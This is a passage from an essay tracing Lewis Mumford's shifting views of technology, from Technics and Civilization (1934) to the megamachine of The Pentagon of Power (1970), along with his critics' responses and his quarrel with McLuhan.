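As Geselbracht describes Mumford's version, post-historic man would first make the earth uniform by clearing away "useless" grasslands, woods and lakes, levelling mountains for their ores or for the pleasure of bulldozing them, and giving every latitude the same seasonless climate. Then he would make himself fit these surroundings. Sedatives, hypnotics, surgery and genetic tampering would remove whatever was wayward or unpredictable in people, until each was "a creature under constant mechanical pressure from incubator to incinerator". History would stop because nothing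 left in nature or in people could produce a surprise.

In 1944 Mumford had expected repressed drives to break out in violence. Post-historic man, by contrast, has no drives left to repress, because drugs and surgery have removed them. Both fears come from the same diagnosis of the modern personality, but Mumford did not settle which outcome was likelier. Some of the means already existed in 1956, when doctors were prescribing tranquilizers and performing lobotomies. The uniform climate was a guess, and the picture as a whole depends on nobody objecting along the way.

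Mumford himself objected, and he thought others could too. He still believed that people who face their past can reject parts of it and recover possibilities that earlier generations abandoned. Some readers nevertheless called the postwar Mumford a gloomy determinist, someone who thinks technology fixes the course of society whatever people want. The historian Casey Blake disagreed in a 1991 obituary, citing Mumford's criticism in the 1950s of Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's highways. Mumford would have had little reason to criticize Moses, or to campaign against nuclear weapons in the same years, if he had thought the outcome was settled.

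### "Something of a museum piece"

In 1959, twenty-five years after *Technics and Civilization* appeared, the journal *Daedalus* printed Mumford's own appraisal of the book. Loeb quotes him calling it "something of a museum piece" and saying he had "assumed, quite mistakenly" that there was evidence of "a weakening of faith in the religion of the machine".

In the second remark, Mumford admits a mistake about people's beliefs. Neither remark is a retraction of his technical case for the small electric workshop, or of his warning that better machines would not be enough. In his essay on extermination bombing from the same year, he still put human choices before machines, as he had in the 1951 lectures when he put the division of labor before the automatic machine.

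The mistake was still serious. Critics had asked who would bring about the change he wanted, and a public already losing its faith in the machine would have been part of an answer. Once he stopped believing that the public was losing this faith, he had less reason to expect decentralized industry, though it remained technically possible. By then he also had a better explanation for the delay. He had said in the lectures that modern people "had nevertheless made the Machine the symbol of life itself", and people do not readily abandon such a symbol because a more convenient motor becomes available.

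Mumford did not disown *Technics and Civilization*. He wrote a new introduction for the 1963 edition, and the University of Chicago Press still prints it before the book's eight chapters. The last two chapters are still "Assimilation of the Machine", which sets out what people might learn from mechanical order, and "Orientation".

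## The later books and the dispute over how much he changed (1964–1970)

In 1934 Mumford had divided the history of the machine into three phases and placed his hopes in the third, the age of electricity. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he described two kinds of technology that had existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. Democratic technics is small-scale production that stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. Authoritarian technics is large-scale production that a central power directs. He thought the authoritarian kind was immensely powerful but unstable, and the democratic kind weak but durable.

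In 1934 Mumford expected the next stage of technology to be the good one. By 1964 he favored the oldest kind, which he called democratic technics and thought would soon disappear unless people changed course. A small shop with its own electric motors still fits his definition of democratic technics, but he no longer gave electricity as a reason for hope, because he now cared most about who directed the machine.

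He cited the pottery of fifth-century Athens and the textiles of Damascus as proof that craftsmen had kept some freedom even under harsh rulers. Athens is an awkward example because slaves worked in some of its potteries.

### The magnificent bribe

The old authoritarian systems relied on slavery and the whip. Mumford asked why free people had "surrendered so easily" to the new one, and answered that it gave everyone a share in the goods, which was one of democracy's promises. People could have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that only a few had enjoyed before. In return, they had to ask for nothing the system did not provide and take everything it did, in the amounts it required. He called this bargain a "magnificent bribe". Mumford did not deny that the goods were real, and said a better economy would make good use of them.

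*Technics and Civilization* described financiers and soldiers holding back the new technology, but gave ordinary people little part in this. The idea of the bribe explains their part. If nearly everyone gains from the present arrangement, nearly everyone has a reason to keep it. This explains the 1950s and 1960s better, but it also makes change harder to imagine.

Mumford overstated the second half of the bargain when he wrote, "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains." An American family in 1964 could still refuse a television. His claim is more convincing for goods that change everyone's surroundings. When most households own cars, shops and jobs move to where drivers can reach them, and a family without a car loses a choice it never agreed to give up. Mumford's own proposals depended on people still having plenty of choices. He complained that cars were destroying cities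 and wanted planners to redesign the streets for people on foot. He also welcomed a move away from hospital routine in childbirth, and hoped that people would use their new leisure for skilled work that mass production could not do.

### From the clock to the pyramid

*Technics and Civilization* gives a leading role to the clock, which medieval monks used to regulate their day. Picon calls this analysis pioneering, though he doubts that the clock's effect was as clear-cut as Mumford claimed. In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), Mumford moved the machine's origin back some four thousand years, to Egypt and Mesopotamia, and argued that the first complex machine was made up of people.

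He meant this almost literally. The New Republic's *Mind Over Matter*, a favorable review by Stanley Kauffmann, quotes the definition Mumford adapted from the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, in which a machine is a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that works under human control to use energy and perform work. Mumford said the gangs that built the pyramids met this definition, although their parts were "made of human bone, nerve, and muscle". He called such an organization the megamachine.

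Mumford explained how a king could assemble a megamachine, his term for a mass of people organized to work as a machine. Farmers produced a surplus of grain, and officials stored it in guarded granaries, so whoever handed out the grain could control the people who depended on it. Scribes developed writing to keep the accounts, and written orders later made it possible to find out who had failed to carry them out. Soldiers were necessary, but force alone could not hold so many people to one task, so the king claimed to be a god or a god's agent. Priests who could predict the movements of the sun and planets supported his claim, and they owed their positions to him.

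Mumford gave the kings credit for canals and cities, and for breaking down the isolation of small communities, but he also saw great harm in their rule. He cited the archaeologist Henri Frankfort on a cemetery in Middle Egypt, where the graves from the period when kings were building pyramids contain the fewest and worst-made goods. One prince's tomb took the income of twelve towns. The same organization could build a pyramid or knock down a city wall, and Mumford thought that mass labor and mass killing had developed together.

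Archaeologists later excavated the workers' settlement at Giza and found bakeries and the tombs of laborers, which suggests that the state looked after its workforce better than Mumford's phrase "ruthless physical coercion" implies. The bakeries do fit his point about grain well. His comparison of the workforce to a machine also has a more general flaw, because the laborers in his account, unlike the parts of a steam engine, had to believe in the king. He later rested his hopes on this need for belief.

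The idea was not entirely new to him. Picon observes that in 1934 Mumford already used "machine" for organized groups of people as well as for mechanical devices, and *Technics and Civilization* briefly mentions the men who hauled stones for the pyramids. In 1967 he moved this example to the start of his history, which changed what he could expect from electricity. A better source of power might help to repair the damage if coal had done most of it, but if the trouble began with kings who commanded labor, the new power might only help later rulers.

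### The new pyramids

The second volume, *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), brings the megamachine up to date. Modern states took over the powers of kings and revived compulsory military service. The dictatorships of Stalin and Hitler brought back terror and forced labor, and the American atomic program then supplied a weapon no ancient ruler could have had. Mumford cast the wartime president as the king and the secret community of scientists as the priesthood. His list of modern pyramids included skyscrapers, nuclear reactors, superhighways, space rockets and underground shelters, which he likened to tombs.

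Mumford thought that the pyramids had made the Pharaoh's claim to be a god easier to believe, and that these new works did the same for modern technology. This is a good account of the race to the moon, which two governments ran largely for prestige, but a poor one of highways, which people use to get to work. He was also careless with figures. He says that twenty years of the atomic energy program cost $35 billion, more than all American military spending in the Second World War, but the war cost the United States around $300 billion.

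Electricity now played a very different part in his argument. In 1964 he had written that the ancient megamachine broke down when a message failed to arrive, and that its human parts sometimes disobeyed. Electric communication removes the first weakness and automation reduces the second. The telephone lines that Mumford had welcomed in 1934 can carry orders from a center and information back to it. Henry Ford's village factories had already worked under this kind of control.

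Computers, then large machines operated by governments and companies, alarmed him most. Loeb recounts that Mumford wrote to his friend Frederic Osborn that they made the megamachine more frightening than he had suspected even "in my most pessimistic moments". In the 1970 book, a "Central Computer" replaces the divine king. Mumford expected that it would eventually observe every action and conversation, and perhaps every dream, and that this would destroy personal autonomy. But he added that such a future, "though possible, is not determined".

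Mumford was calmer about what computers could do. He thought them useful as long as people checked the programs and made the final decision themselves. He also thought that a computer could follow a program but never invent one, though computers now write programs. He cited the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 landing as evidence that computers were overrated, but this was a weak example because the computer kept working through its overload alarms. A better example, which he gave in 1964, was that the astronaut John Glenn had to take over by hand when his capsule's automatic controls went wrong.

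Mumford wrote his angriest pages about Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who thought that electronic communication was turning the world into a "global village". McLuhan's New Sciences' *Mumford on McLuhan* collects them. Mumford called the global village "a humbug", arguing that people can really communicate only if they share a culture. He also feared that if computers replaced books, nobody could consult the past without permission from whoever ran the computers. He cited his own pages of 1934 to show that McLuhan had not been the first to write about these subjects. He had some right to cite them, since he had already warned about radio there, but he had also been more hopeful about electric communication in those pages than in anything he wrote in 1970.

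McLuhan drafted a seventeen-page reply in February 1973 but never published it. He wrote that he had lost patience by page 295 because Mumford could not deal with the change "from hardware to software". *McLuhan on Mumford 1* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2025) quotes him insisting that people should learn how literate and electronic cultures differ before they judge either. That was a reasonable request of a critic who had described McLuhan's ideas as a disease. But Mumford was asking who would control the new media, and a better understanding of how people experience them does not answer that question.

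### Walking out

Mumford thought the ancient megamachine's one lasting legacy was the belief that it was "absolutely irresistible" and, for those who did not oppose it, "ultimately beneficent". This belief is the myth of his title, and if the system depends on it, people can weaken the system by ceasing to believe. Mumford ended *The Pentagon of Power* on this hope, writing that the "gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically" once people choose to leave. Each person could begin with "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal".

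The historian Rosalind Williams found this naive, arguing that the myths may be empty but "the systems themselves are quite real". Swer replies that Mumford meant withdrawal only as a first step. People would then have to form a new shared picture of the world, which Mumford called an idolum, and rebuild their surroundings to match it. Reformers who skipped this stage would keep the old assumptions and repeat the old patterns. Swer adds that nobody needs to destroy an oppressive system once people have lost the will to run it.

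Swer is right about what Mumford meant, but this only partly answers Williams. In Mumford's own history, the king had a guarded granary as well as a myth, so a laborer who stopped believing the myth still depended on the king for food. Automation makes the problem worse. Mumford had said in 1964 that it freed the system from disobedient human parts, and the more it does so, the less people can achieve by walking out. Factories, armies and laboratories still needed millions of people in 1970, so a mass refusal could have had a large effect, but it would have required organization, and Mumford said little about that.

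The historian who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books (November 1970) thought that the line about the prison gates "does not even sound convincing as rhetoric". He wrote that Mumford offered a critique and a warning, but no alternative beyond a change of mind. Wright had said much the same in 1934. In 1970 Mumford was still asking people to choose carefully among the things the machine offered, as he had in the 1951 lectures, but he now thought that a society living on the bribe would treat "continence and selectivity" as unforgivable sins.

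### "Prophet of doom"

*The Pentagon of Power* reached a large public. The Book-of-the-Month Club made it a main selection, and the *New Yorker* ran parts of it in four issues. Physics Today's *Are physicists to blame?*, an editorial of December 1970, called it the most sophisticated argument yet for blaming science for the damage to the environment. Other readers had had enough. The *New York Times* critic Christopher Lehmann-Haupt called Mumford "perhaps our most distinguished flagellator", and the sociologist Lewis Coser called him a "prophet of doom" who hated almost everything modern. The first volume had already met with the headline TIME's *Back to the Luddites?*

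Mumford told The Harvard Crimson in January 1969 that he found it "hilariously funny that people think I despise technology". As a boy he had wanted to be an electrical engineer. According to the jacket of the 1967 volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, the book was not a prophecy of doom, and people could overcome their errors. The jacket was publicity, but Mumford himself had written in the 1964 essay that he was giving a warning, not a prediction. He later compared himself to Jonah, the biblical prophet who brings bad news so that his hearers will change their ways. He said he would die happy if his tombstone called him "an absolute fool" because none of his predictions had come true.

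This answers the charge of fatalism, since there is no point in warning people who cannot act, but it does not show that he had weighed the gains and losses of modern technology fairly. The reviewer in the New York Review of Books objected that no preindustrial society had ever come close to abolishing famine, poverty or early death on a large scale. Famines between 1867 and 1870 had stretched from India to Spain, and most history books hardly mentioned them. Most of the world's people in 1970 believed that technology had brought them a large net gain, or soon would, and they had good grounds for thinking so. The reviewer doubted that many Indians or Indonesians would worry about the dangers of having too much. Mumford's term "bribe" describes rich countries, and people who have just begun to eat properly might well object to it.

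The same reviewer agreed with Mumford's attack on experts who accept only what they can measure as knowledge, especially when they plan cities and economies. He blamed the larger damage on an economy of unlimited accumulation, which scientists could do little to restrain on their own.

### A swing or a steady course?

Loeb describes a swing in Mumford's books "from hopefulness to despair", citing Casey Blake's 1990 work. He finds the optimism of 1934 gone from the 1967 volume. This is true of the volume's expectations, but Loeb also says that Mumford "was no defeatist" and ended the second volume with a gesture toward renewal, so "despair" is too strong even by Loeb's own account. Picon more cautiously describes a move from optimism to worry. He connects it with the growing hold of large technical and economic organizations on postwar society, which suggests a gradual change.

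Swer finds "a remarkable consistency in both purpose and position", although he allows that Mumford's views shifted somewhat. He also rejects the common description of Mumford as a technological determinist. In Swer's reading, Mumford always explained machines by the state of the human mind, so people who recover their own balance can recover control of their machines. The texts support this reading. In the 1964 essay, Mumford denied that the danger came from any particular invention and traced it to compulsions older than the wheel. His remark that "no further choice remains" describes what follows after people have chosen, although it sounds deterministic. *Reframing Technology* (2024) likewise places Mumford, along with McLuhan, among the writers who challenged the idea that technology drives history.

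Yet Mumford kept the same theory of the mind while changing his forecast completely. Swer's evidence shows that he believed in both 1934 and 1970 that human aims shape machines. Loeb's shows that in 1934 he thought the newest machines made a decentralized life easier to achieve, but by 1970 he thought they made central control easier.

Recent writers have been more interested in applying Mumford's ideas than in dating his change of mind. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), a paper on AI software that writes up medical consultations, contrasts him with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who denied that a democratic technics was possible. According to the paper, Mumford still believed that people could redirect technological development. *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, an essay published in Compact in April 2026, cites the books of 1934 and 1970 together as a single case against blind faith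 in technology. This reflects the earlier book's warnings but leaves out its hopes for electricity.

In 1970 The New York Review of Books said that Mumford's message "has varied less than the size and attention of his audiences". The reviewer traced that message through Geddes to nineteenth-century critics of science and of capitalism. This account fits Mumford's complaints well, since they are much the same in *The Culture of Cities* as in *The Pentagon of Power*, but it doesn't explain his approval of the electric grain grinder.

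Mumford emphasized continuity. Novak reports that when Mumford reread his early writings for his autobiographical books, he found in them many of the ideas he had spent his life developing. But he was choosing what to reprint, and by then he knew what he was looking for. The preface he wrote in spring 1970 for a new edition of *The Culture of Cities* is better evidence, because he had to decide whether to revise an old book. Mumford reprinted the book "without altering a word". He said that later work had called for only minor revisions, and that the chapters critics had rejected, on the breakdown of the giant city and on regional planning, had become the most important ones. He recommended the last chapters of *The Pentagon of Power* to readers who wanted to go further.

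Mumford evidently saw no conflict between the regional plan of 1938 and the megamachine of 1970. He also had a practical reason for the reprint, since he did not expect to write the book on the future of cities that would have replaced it. In the preface he defends the plan but does not say that electric power would help bring it about. The book had guided the planners of the New Towns in Britain, and underground schools of planning had used it in occupied Poland, the Netherlands and Greece. He wrote that fashion had turned to towers and expressways after the war.

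In 1959 Mumford called *Technics and Civilization* "something of a museum piece", which Loeb treats as a dismissal of the book. But Mumford may have been half joking, as he was in the 1970 preface. There he recalled that a professor of planning had used the same phrase in the mid-1950s to dismiss *The Culture of Cities*, and he answered that he only wished he had written more "Museum Pieces".
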